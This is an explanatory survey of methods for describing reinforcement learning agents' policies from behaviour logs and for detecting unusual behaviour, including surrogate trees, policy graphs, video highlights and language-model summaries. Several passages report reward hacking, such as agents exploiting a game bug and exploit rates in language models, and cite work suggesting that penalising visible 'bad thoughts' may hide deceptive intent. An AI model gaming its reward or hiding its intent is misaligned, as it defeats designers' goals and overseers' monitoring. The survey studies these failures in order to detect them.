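# Describing reinforcement learning agents from their behaviour logs and detecting when they behave unusually

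## Agents, logs and what counts as unusual behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated robot or a software project, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, whose weights reveal very little about how the agent will behave, so people study a behaviour log, a stored record of the agent's runs. They condense the log into a policy description, a text stating what the agent typically does across many situations. They also search it for outliers, cases where behaviour departs from a baseline that counts as normal, and give those to a person to examine. The two tasks are related because identifying outliers requires some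 knowledge of the agent's usual behaviour.

### From the agent to its log

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may cover only part of the state, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then yields a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state, $s_{t+1}$. Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process, or a partially observable one when $o_t$ leaves something out. Where the agent sees everything, many papers write $s_t$ for both. The rest of the notation is short:

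- The policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ on observing $o$.
- The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Dynamics" is another word for it.
- A trajectory $\tau = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, o_T)$ is the record of one run, or episode.
- A behaviour log $B = \{\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_N\}$ is a collection of $N$ trajectories.
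- The value $V(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s, a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. Both sums usually multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, so that later rewards count for less.

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) define trajectories and logs this way in *From Actions to Words*. One of their test tasks, Unlock, comes from MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. The agent must find a key, carry it to a locked door and open the door. The run below is an invented example. Positions are relative to the direction the agent faces, and in this version only opening the door earns a reward.

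| $t$ | In front | Key | Door | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | floor | 2 ahead | 1 ahead, 2 right | move forward | 0 |
| 1 | key | 1 ahead | 2 right | pick up | 0 |
| 2 | floor | held | 2 right | turn left | 0 |
| 3 | wall | held | out of view | turn right | 0 |
| 4 | floor | held | 2 right | turn right | 0 |
| 5 | floor | held | 2 ahead | move forward | 0 |
| 6 | locked door | held | 1 ahead | open | 1 |

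The rows for $t = 2$ and $t = 4$ contain the same observation, followed by different actions. The actions differ because the policy gives each action a probability and the agent samples from these probabilities, not because of a recording error. Here the agent turned away from the door once, then turned back and carried on.

A program can record such a log in a loop. It resets the environment, draws an action from the policy, stores the observation and action with the reward and episode number, advances the environment, and repeats until the run ends. In an earlier version of *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) ran three agents on Unlock for 500 episodes each. An agent with a wide field of view opened the door in 93% of episodes and took about 20 steps on average. One that saw only a three-by-three patch of cells succeeded in 77% and took about 44 steps. An agent that acted at random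 never succeeded. These figures rank the three agents but don't show what the agent with the narrow view does in its extra 24 steps.

### Describing a policy, as against explaining an action

Explaining why the agent turned left at $t = 2$ in the log above accounts for a single action, which the literature calls a local explanation. A policy description is global, meaning that it covers the agent's behaviour as a whole, for example: "The agent fetches the key, carries it to the door and opens it, with an occasional wasted turn." Logs from many runs are needed to show that the wasted turn is occasional.

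There are two broad ways to describe a policy as a whole. Extractive methods choose clips from the log and leave the viewer to work out the pattern. Abstractive methods write the pattern down, as the sentence about the wasted turn does. Clips show real behaviour, but people can watch only a few, and Admoni and colleagues point to experiments in which viewers' interpretation of a policy depended heavily on which clips they saw. A written description spares the reader that work, but a language model can produce a fluent, plausible account that doesn't match what the agent does. Fidelity is how closely a description matches the agent's behaviour. The term also applies to a surrogate model, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the policy in a form people can read.

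### Four things that go by the name of anomaly

Anomaly detection means picking out data that differ substantially from normal data. Most methods were developed for images, sound and text, where the detector receives a finished item. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sequential decisions need separate treatment because an agent's actions help produce the data that follow. In their example, an agent drives over a shelf whose position has changed. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, so one small change leads to several, most of them caused by the agent.

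They also complain that many published detectors for reinforcement learning solve ordinary pattern-recognition problems. Researchers flip the agent's camera image upside down or add random noise, and standard image software could very likely detect these changes. Their position paper has no experiments, but Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) had to allow for the same feedback when they built a set of test faults in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They could add sensor noise to a stored log afterwards, but they had to rerun the agent to simulate a jammed engine because the fault affected every later state.

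Müller and colleagues define the detector's task as deciding whether the agent is acting in a familiar or an unfamiliar context, where the context determines the possible states and the dynamics. The detector does not observe the context directly and has to infer it. Under this definition, every anomaly lies in the agent's surroundings, but other authors use "anomaly" more broadly.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sensory anomaly" for a change in the sensors that alters $o_t$ but not $P$. For example, the door has not moved, but the agent's reading places it one cell too far to the left. A "semantic anomaly" is a change in $P$ itself, as when the floor becomes slippery and "move forward" now carries the agent two cells. The name is a little unfortunate because it comes from supervised learning,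 where a semantic shift is a change in the labels, such as new classes of object in a set of photographs. Reinforcement learning has no such labels, so the term here means only that the world responds differently to the same action. Older papers use the terms "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies, and "out-of-distribution" sometimes covers both kinds and sometimes only the change in dynamics. Both kinds are environmental anomalies, and they can occur together. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice corrupts the camera image and makes the road slippery.

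A behavioural anomaly is a departure in the agent's own choices. For example, an agent holding a key walks away from the door, although its sensors and the room have not changed. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) attributes anomalous decision sequences to an anomalous intention (a different goal) or an unexpected transition (different dynamics). Its examples include taxi drivers who take detours to raise the fare and a ship that leaves the usual route to an island. The two causes are hard to separate from a log alone because, as the paper notes, the ship may have met bad weather. A jammed engine poses the same problem. Mittag and colleagues record the action the policy commanded separately from the one the machine carried out. If the log held only the action carried out, a broken part would look like a strange decision.

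In the remaining sense, behaviour is unusual when one group of agents shows it more than others do. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for actions that are over-represented in one group relative to others. Suppose ten agents learn the key task under one reward and ten under another, and every agent in the second group circles the room before touching the key. Circling is normal within that group, so a search there for rare events would miss it, and it stands out only when the two groups are compared.

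### Unusual, wrong, or both

Unusual behaviour does not imply that anything has gone wrong. The left turn in the log above may be rare, but it does no harm. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous, and Zhong and colleagues warn that a distinctive pattern may only reflect a preference for a different debugging strategy.

Behaviour that is wrong but entirely regular is harder to deal with. Its main source is reward hacking, in which an agent gains a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which they train the agent on because it is easier to measure or optimise. If the designers of the key task added a small reward for every pick-up, hoping to speed up learning, an agent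 might do better by picking up and dropping the key for ever than by opening the door. Similarly, when Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level and collected the reward without flying.

A proxy reward can be wrong because it gives the right quantities the wrong weights, substitutes one quantity for another (such as average speed for travel time), or measures only part of the area or period that matters. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four environments, and five of them led to policies with a lower true reward. Reward hacking occurred even though the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so checking that the two usually agree gives little protection.

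If an agent hacks its reward in run after run, a detector that uses the agent's own past as its baseline will find nothing unusual. Pan and colleagues instead use a trusted policy as the baseline, one that people have checked and found acceptable. Comparing groups can also work if some groups behave well, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens when a misbehaviour is equally common in all of them. The faults a detector can find therefore depend on what someone chose to treat as normal before scoring began.

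### Measuring a detector

Most detectors output an anomaly score $z$, a number that rises as behaviour departs from the baseline. Someone sets a threshold, and the detector flags anything that scores above it. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 runs, 20 of which are truly anomalous.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
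| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of anomalies that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 16 of 65, or about 25%.
- The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the detector flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, here about 0.38. It is high only when both are high.

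Because normal runs outnumber anomalous ones by 49 to 1, three flags in four are wrong even at a false positive rate of 5%. People who receive many false flags start to ignore them, which Müller and colleagues call alert fatigue. It also matters whether the rate is measured per episode or per step. Nasvytis and colleagues aim to flag at most 1% of anomaly-free episodes, whereas a rate of 1% per step would produce about five false flags in every run of 500 steps.

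AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. If two anomalous runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal runs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the anomalous run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not take into account how rare anomalies are, so when they are rare, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise far more false flags than true ones. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, does depend on rarity.

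Published AUROC figures are not all comparable. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so their figures cannot fall below 0.5. Mittag and colleagues found that some scores drift upward towards the end of any run, which inflates the AUROC when nothing unusual has happened. They correct for this with matched-time AUROC, which compares each anomalous score with a score from a clean run at the same step.

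Another measure is detection delay, the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first flag. For a method that ranks actions for a human reader instead of flagging them, Zhong and colleagues count how many actions the reader must read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour.

### The logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command line, and its log is a transcript. A turn typically contains some written reasoning, a tool call (open a file, edit a line, run the tests) and the text the tool returned. In the notation above, the tool call is $a_t$ and everything the model has read so far is $o_t$. The reward is often either missing or given only once, at the end, when the tests pass or fail.

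Transcripts are already in words, but they are long and dense. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) gives short labels to the thoughts and actions of SWE-agent, a system that fixes reported software bugs, and ties each label to a quotation. Thirty-two runs produced 2,289 labels, or about 70 a run. The written reasoning is convenient evidence but not always reliable. Zhong and colleagues cite work from OpenAI in which penalising "bad thoughts" may have removed signs of deceptive intent from the visible text without removing the intent itself.

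It is mostly unknown how much of the behaviour in these transcripts comes from reinforcement learning. Developers commonly use it alongside other methods in the later stages of training, and models with more of it tend to differ in general capability too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports an exploit rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a language model from late 2024, and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant tuned by reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this gap as suggestive only, since it comes from one model family under one test design. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which adapts a set of simple grid worlds to language models, concludes that reward hacking follows from capable models optimising proxy objectives, whatever the training choices, and that reinforcement learning does not correct it. Both results can be true if reinforcement learning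 amplifies an existing tendency. But most studies that monitor language-model agents examine finished models without a differently trained variant for comparison, so an oddity in such a transcript is evidence about the whole system and seldom about its reinforcement learning in particular.

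## Descriptions built from a simplified copy of the policy

A log from a game or a control task consists of numbers, such as positions, speeds and action codes. One way to describe the agent in sentences is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the log and then put the surrogate's rules into words. The wording may misstate the surrogate, and the surrogate may copy the agent badly, in which case even an accurate description of the surrogate can be false of the agent.

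### Template sentences

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built an early system of this kind for robots that work alongside people. A programmer marks the important variables and functions in the robot's software and defines predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the key is directly in front". The system learns a model of the robot's behaviour from demonstrations. When someone asks when the robot takes a certain action, the system gathers the states in which it takes that action, looks for a short combination of predicates that covers them, and uses it to fill in a sentence template. For the key-and-door log, the question "When does the agent pick up?" would yield "The agent picks up when the key is directly in front." Hayes and Shah applied the method to hand-written rule-based controllers and to reinforcement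 learning agents that used lookup tables or neural networks.

A template can't invent details, but McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *CAPS* that the method often produced no description at all, especially as the amount of data grew. They suspect this is because it keeps a predicate only if it holds in every state of the group. For example, the agent in the log turned right twice, once facing a wall with the door out of view and once with the door to its right. "Holding the key" is true both times, so it is kept. If the log also included a run in which the agent turned right while still looking for the key, that predicate would be dropped too.

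### Abstract policy graphs

Answers to single questions don't show how one piece of behaviour leads to the next. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, draw the whole policy as a graph instead. Each node is an abstract state, meaning a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each edge carries the probability of moving from one group to another. Their program needs the policy, its value function $V(s)$ and a set of recorded transitions (state, action, next state), with every state written as yes-or-no features. It works as follows:

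1. It discards transitions in which the current policy would now act differently, so it can reuse old data from training. It sorts the rest into one group per action.
2. Within each group $c$ it computes how much each feature $f$ matters:

$$I_f(c) = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

Here $q_{f0}$ and $q_{f1}$ are the average values $V(s)$ of the states where the feature is off and on, and $p_{f0}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the shares of such states.
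3. It finds the group and feature with the largest $|I_f(c)|$ and splits that group in two on that feature. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.
4. It draws an edge from group $i$ to group $j$ and labels it with the share of transitions from $i$ that end in $j$.

In the key-and-door log, the group "move forward" contains the steps $t = 0$ and $t = 5$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return is 0.53 from $t = 0$ and 0.90 from $t = 5$. If these returns are used as estimates of the values, the importance of "holding the key" is $(0.53 - 0.90) \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}$, which has an absolute value of about 0.18. With a threshold of 0.1, the program splits the group into "moves forward without the key" and "moves forward with the key".

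Each group of states is labelled with the feature values from the splits that created it. Among states where the agent takes the same action, having those values is necessary and sufficient for membership, so a reader can also see from the label which features make no difference in that group. This holds only to the extent that the value function is a good measure of similarity between states. Topin and Veloso chose it because trained agents usually come with one, but two states can have the same expected reward and require different sequences of actions to obtain it.

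They also assume a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but the agent in the log turns in different directions from the same state at $t = 2$ and $t = 4$. The first step of the program would discard one of these turns as not belonging to the policy. If it discarded the left turn, the description would omit the agent's one wasted move.

The tests used PrereqWorld, a synthetic production task in which the agent makes an item from other items, which it may have to make first. With 15 items there are 32,768 possible states. The graphs correctly identified which features mattered in a state more than 93% of the time when given transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time when given transitions from 80%. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, while the number of states rose from 32 to over a billion. But the policies came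 from value iteration, an exact method for small problems, so these results involve no neural network and no errors in the value function.

### CAPS

McCalmon and colleagues kept the graph but changed how the groups form and what the labels contain. Their program, CAPS, takes at most 500 steps of behaviour, each with the state, the action, the next state, the value, and a measure of the policy's uncertainty. It adds artificial points scattered evenly over the same space and trains a decision tree to tell real points from artificial ones. The leaves where real points are concentrated become the clusters. Cutting the tree at a lower height merges clusters and gives a smaller graph.

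To choose the height $l$, CAPS minimises

$$\frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l}\big(V_{\text{gt}}(c) - V_{\text{est}}(c)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \alpha\,|C_l|$$

where $C_l$ is the set of clusters at that height. The first term compares the average value of a cluster's states, $V_{\text{gt}}$, with the value that the graph implies, $V_{\text{est}}$, which is the discounted average over the clusters that come next. It is small when the graph gets the transitions right. The second is the entropy of the actions within a cluster, which is zero if the agent always does the same thing there. The third charges a price $\alpha$ for every node. Larger graphs lower the first two terms and raise the third. The formula has an awkward property: multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the first term by a hundred and leaves the others alone, so the program may choose a different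 graph for an agent that behaves exactly as before.

CAPS labels the edges of its graph with actions and their probabilities, so the graph still shows the wasted turn. Suppose one node covers the three steps at which the agent holds the key and the door is not straight ahead. The agent turned left at one of these steps and right at the other two. Two of the transitions lead back to the same node, and one leads to "door straight ahead". A reader can see from the loop that the agent sometimes takes longer than necessary.

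CAPS labels the nodes after building the graph, so poor predicates make the wording worse but do not affect the graph's fidelity. Users supply the predicates and sort them into sets whose members exclude each other, such as "moving left quickly" and "moving right quickly". A predicate enters a node's label if it holds in more than a chosen share of the node's states, so one contrary state no longer removes it. CAPS joins predicates from the same set with "or". It joins predicates from different sets with "and" if they are strongly correlated and with "or" if they are not. Tolerating contrary states makes the labels vaguer. One label for CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, includes the phrase "cart is either moving left or right", which rules out very little.

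McCalmon and colleagues tested CAPS on Blackjack, the grid task Cliffworld, CartPole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car. They measured fidelity as the share of the agent's actions that matched the graph's over about 2,000 steps. CAPS did about as well as two earlier graph methods, or better, on every task except Cliffworld. The earlier methods were one by Topin and Veloso and a 2016 one by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor. The Cliffworld agent behaved so regularly that Topin and Veloso's graph could practically memorise the action for each state.

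The user study used Mountain Car, where a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Online workers saw one frame and one graph. They picked the node that matched the frame, learned the correct node, and then predicted the agent's next action.

| Graph shown | People | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
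| Abstract policy graph (2019) | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' graph (2016) | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract reports 80% for CAPS against 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest. The gap is large either way, but it doesn't show that the clustering is better, because neither rival graph had sentences on its nodes. The workers may simply have done better with CAPS because they could read those sentences.

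*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) later added answers to "what if" questions. The program forces a different action at a node where the policy favours one action unusually strongly, lets the agent continue, and reports how long it takes to finish and how likely it is to fail. A stored log is no longer enough, because this method needs a running environment and about 100,000 samples to train the failure predictor. After using the tool on Mountain Car, 21 of 44 students felt more confident that they understood the agent and 8 felt less confident. On an easier grid task, 15 of 51 felt more confident and 10 felt less confident.

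### From a decision tree to a sentence

A decision tree can also copy the policy directly. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, and each leaf at the end names an action. Here is a small tree, written by hand, for the key-and-door log, with the steps that reach each leaf:

```
Does the agent hold the key?
├─ no:  Is the key directly in front?
│       ├─ yes: pick up         (t = 1)
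│       └─ no:  move forward    (t = 0)
└─ yes: Is the door straight ahead?
        ├─ no:  turn right      (t = 2, 3, 4)
        └─ yes: Is it directly in front?
                ├─ yes: open          (t = 6)
                └─ no:  move forward  (t = 5)
```

The tree matches six of the seven actions. No tree with one action per leaf could match all seven, because the observations at $t = 2$ and $t = 4$ are the same.

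To explain the move at $t = 5$, a program follows the questions from the top and finds that the agent holds the key and that the door is straight ahead but not directly in front. A template turns this path into "The agent moves forward because it holds the key and the door is straight ahead but not directly in front." A language model might write "The agent has the key and is walking up to the door to open it." The second version reads better, but "to open it" is an inference about purpose that is not in the path.

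Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced this combination of tree, path and language model in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*. Their prompt contains a description of the task, an explanation of what a path means, some worked examples, and the path and action to explain. It also instructs the model that if something important in the observation is missing from the path, the agent may not take it into account. This instruction is risky. At $t = 3$ the agent faced a wall, but the tree above never tests for walls. A language model could conclude that the agent ignores them, when the tree was actually built from too few examples to need that test. Zhang, Guo and colleagues caution that the path shows only rules the agent *may* have used, since the tree is an approximation.

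In this first version, the researchers fitted the tree to recorded runs. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the second version, used DAgger, which lets the tree act for a while, collects the states it reaches and adds the agent's own choices in those states to the training data. This helps because one wrong choice can take the tree to states that the agent never reached and the original log doesn't cover. However, DAgger requires querying the agent, which someone with only a stored log cannot do.

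### How well the language model explained

The tests used a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Neither sees the whole map. The agents followed one of three strategies. Under "exploit" they dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, under "explore" they searched every room first, and under "fixed" they moved in a set pattern and ignored both. GPT-4, then a leading language model, explained their actions from the tree path, from a sample of the agent's states and actions, or from the current observation alone. The researchers graded the explanations by hand. In the table, each figure for "exploit" and "explore" is based on 20 samples and covers ambiguous moments, when both strategies would have produced the same action.

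| Given to GPT-4 | Identified "exploit" | Identified "explore" | Identified "fixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Sampled states and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Observation only | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 described the agent as behaving sensibly by default. Its descriptions looked accurate when the agent did behave sensibly and failed almost completely when it didn't. This is the worst kind of failure for detecting unusual behaviour, so the surrogate was clearly useful here.

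The path was less useful for detail. When an exploring agent was heading for a distant room, the explanations named the right destination 25% of the time. When an exploiting agent was about to complete its current goal, predictions of its next action were right in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with sampled behaviour, because the path contains the rules for the present action and little about what follows. With sampled behaviour from the fixed strategy, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of next actions but did not identify the reason for any of them.

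Hallucinations (invented content) appeared in 0 to 15% of the path-based explanations, depending on strategy and situation. They appeared in 12 to 60% of explanations based on the observation alone, and in about half of those based on sampled behaviour. Giving GPT-4 raw examples sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it none, because it was more cautious without them.

Forty people then compared pairs of explanations, giving 1,106 answers. They preferred the path-based explanations to template sentences and to explanations generated from sampled behaviour, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. But their preferences were the same whether or not the rival explanation contained invented facts. They either didn't notice the invented facts or didn't mind them, so a reader's approval is poor evidence that an explanation is true. In a study with ten people,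 asking the model follow-up questions helped mainly when the agent was exploring, which neither the participants nor GPT-4 had expected it to do.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with four language models and added Pacman and a grid world called BabyAI. GPT-4o ranked the explanations over 100 samples per setting. Path-based explanations usually came first, often by a wide margin with the smaller models. With the model Starling on the rescue task, GPT-4o judged them the most correct 68% of the time. But with GPT-4 on Pacman, explanations written without any information about the agent's behaviour came first on correctness, by 40% to 32%. Pacman's goals are familiar, so a good guess may have been enough. The paper also reports that people who read the path-based explanations predicted the agent's actions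 more accurately.

The agents in those rankings followed hand-written policies, because the researchers needed to know each agent's real intention to mark the answers. It is less clear how well the method explains the messier policies that reinforcement learning produces. The error rates also come from 2023 models, which could fit only five examples of behaviour into the prompt in the first version of the study. Current models can read far longer logs, which makes direct summarisation without a surrogate practical.

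### How large the copy has to be

A policy description has to cover the whole tree and not just one path, and here size becomes a problem. Cutting the key-and-door tree back to a given depth, with the most common action at each new leaf, produces the following descriptions:

| Questions in a row | Leaves | Actions matched | Resulting description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 of 7 | Goes to the key and picks it up, turns right until the door is straight ahead, walks up to it and opens it |
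| 2 | 4 | 5 of 7 | Goes to the key and picks it up, turns right until the door is straight ahead, keeps moving forward |
| 1 | 2 | 3 of 7 | Moves forward without the key, turns right with it |

The middle tree never opens the door, and the smallest never picks up the key. Each action happens only once per run, but the task depends on both. In a longer run of 20 steps, a tree that never opened the door but got every other step right would still score 95% for fidelity.

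Large trees avoid such omissions, but they are too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted a tree per agent to 100,000 state-action pairs with 50 features each. At a depth of 15 questions, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and as many leaves. At a depth of 20, it had about 4,200. A single action is still easy to explain, because a path through the smaller tree has at most 15 questions, but describing the whole policy this way would take about 1,800 sentences, one per leaf. The paper offers a cruder overview by counting how often the questions use each feature. For example, 18% of them use the distance to the nearest target. These counts indicate which features the tree relies on, but not how those features affect the agent's actions.

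An oblique tree tests a weighted combination of features at each node, such as twice the speed plus the angle, which makes it shorter than an ordinary tree that tests one feature at a time. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) reviews this and other options. In soft decision trees, each node is a small neural unit and every path contributes to the decision, so the decision can't be described by a single path. The paper's own alternative builds on Voronoi quantisation, which divides a space into cells around central points. All these methods trade off the number of rules against how easy each rule is to read.

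The other option is to prune a large tree after fitting it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts from trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Its best method runs the tree in the environment, counts how often it visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited, and runs the tree again. It keeps the change if the reward has not dropped by more than a set amount and stays above a floor. Otherwise it halves the batch and tries again. On CartPole this reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. On harder tasks, the tree did worse than the original network even before pruning. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the full-sized tree scored 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the network.

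Ringer and Tokic measure success by reward, which does not show how closely the tree matches the network it copies. On one version of Lunar Lander, the tree earned 233 and the network earned 149. They suggest that the simpler policy generalises better, which is useful for building a better lander. But a copy that scores so much higher must behave differently from the network in some situations, so it may mislead someone who wants to know what the network does. They also use the number of leaves to measure readability and ran no user study. They acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to follow than a small one with obscure features.

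Removing the least visited branches first is a sensible way to describe typical behaviour, but it makes unusual behaviour harder to find. If an agent circles the room once in a hundred runs without losing reward, the branch for that behaviour will be among the first removed.

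## Summaries written from whole logs by a language model

A summary written directly from the log doesn't need a surrogate, so it can't inherit a surrogate's mistakes. Before language models made this practical, the main alternative was to show people a video of selected moments and let them work out the pattern.

### Video highlights

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments by how much is at stake in them. They define the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's best and worst options there:

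$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This example uses the key-and-door log with a discount factor of 0.9 and assumes that the agent follows the shortest route after the step in question. At $t = 0$ the best action, moving forward, is worth $0.9^4 = 0.656$. The worst is a turn, which wastes two steps and is worth $0.9^6 = 0.531$, so the importance is 0.125. At $t = 2$ the agent holds the key and the door is to its right. Turning right is worth 0.810, but moving forward takes the agent past the door and is worth 0.531, so the importance is 0.279, more than twice as high.

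The program records clips of the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of them. Once the summary is full, a new state replaces the least important one in it, but only if the new state is more important. In the experiments, the summary held five clips of 40 states each, drawn from 50 simulated games. The most important moments in a game often look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This lets the summary keep less important scenes that differ from the rest.

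Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time and asked 40 people which of two agents should play for them. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times higher with highlights than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the diverse version of the highlights raised the odds again by a factor of 4.2 for the two agents closest in skill.

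Viewers can pick the better player more easily than they can say how it plays. A clip around $t = 2$ in the key-and-door log would show the agent turning left and then back, but a viewer couldn't tell whether this was a habit or a one-off. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their clips don't show how likely a situation is. They also found that people's confidence didn't follow their accuracy, perhaps because viewers don't know what a summary has left out. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which extends the approach to other kinds of notable moment, reports that users sometimes didn't understand which part of the behaviour a clip was highlighting. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may produce similar videos if they act alike in the states that matter most.

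The formula also requires the agent's own $Q$-values, which an ordinary behaviour log doesn't contain, and a badly trained agent's $Q$-values may give poor estimates of what is important.

### Captioning the log

Admoni and colleagues designed SySLLM to write the pattern down instead. It first turns the log into text with two captioners, one for observations and one for actions. In MiniGrid, these are hand-written rules that name the visible objects, give their positions relative to the agent, and translate action codes into phrases. For Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, the observation captioner also lists the agent's inventory, health and unlocked achievements, as well as nearby threats.

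Each step becomes an entry containing the captioned observation, the captioned action, the reward and the episode number. Admoni and colleagues call the collection of entries a textual experience buffer. Here is the key-and-door log captioned with simple rules of this kind. The wording is invented, and the episode number is 1 throughout.

| $t$ | Observation caption | Action caption | Reward so far |
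|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Floor ahead. Key 2 tiles ahead. Locked door 1 tile ahead and 2 to the right. Holding nothing. | move forward | 0 |
| 1 | Key directly ahead. Locked door 2 tiles to the right. Holding nothing. | pick up | 0 |
| 2 | Floor ahead. Locked door 2 tiles to the right. Holding the key. | turn left | 0 |
| 3 | Wall ahead. No door in view. Holding the key. | turn right | 0 |
| 4 | Floor ahead. Locked door 2 tiles to the right. Holding the key. | turn right | 0 |
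| 5 | Floor ahead. Locked door 2 tiles ahead. Holding the key. | move forward | 0 |
| 6 | Locked door directly ahead. Holding the key. | open | 0 |
| End | Open door directly ahead. Holding the key. | (blank) | 1 |

If followed literally, the published pseudocode would omit the last row. It stores each entry before the environment returns the reward and stops when the episode ends, so it would never record the reward for opening the door. The prompt for this task states that a blank action marks a successful ending, which suggests that the working program adds this row.

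### From captions to a summary

The prompt has four parts:

1. General instructions define the task. For Unlock they ask for recurring patterns, ways of handling obstacles, differences between episodes, the randomness of the actions and the agent's field of vision, among other things.
2. The environment context states the goal and the rules.
3. The captioned log follows, in order.
4. The output specification asks for a concise summary in plain language.

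Admoni and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, with logs of 50 episodes for each MiniGrid agent and five for each Crafter agent. The Crafter episodes are long, and the captions for a single one can exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. SySLLM then summarises in stages. Let $D$ be the text to summarise, $\kappa$ the limit, and $S$ one round of summarising:

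$$H(D) = \begin{cases} S(D) & \text{if } |D| \le \kappa \\ H\big(\{H(D_1), \ldots, H(D_M)\}\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D_1, \ldots, D_M$ are separate pieces of $D$ that each fit. Suppose the captioned log has 450,000 tokens (word fragments) and the limit is 100,000. The program cuts the log into five pieces of 90,000 tokens, summarises each, and then summarises the five summaries. If those were still too long together, it would split them again.

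A language model gives a different answer each time it samples, so each round $S$ produces $K$ candidate summaries and keeps one. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, maps each candidate $T_i$ to a vector $\phi(T_i)$. The program computes the average vector, or centroid, and each candidate's distance from it:

$$c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(T_i), \qquad d_i = \lVert \phi(T_i) - c \rVert_2$$

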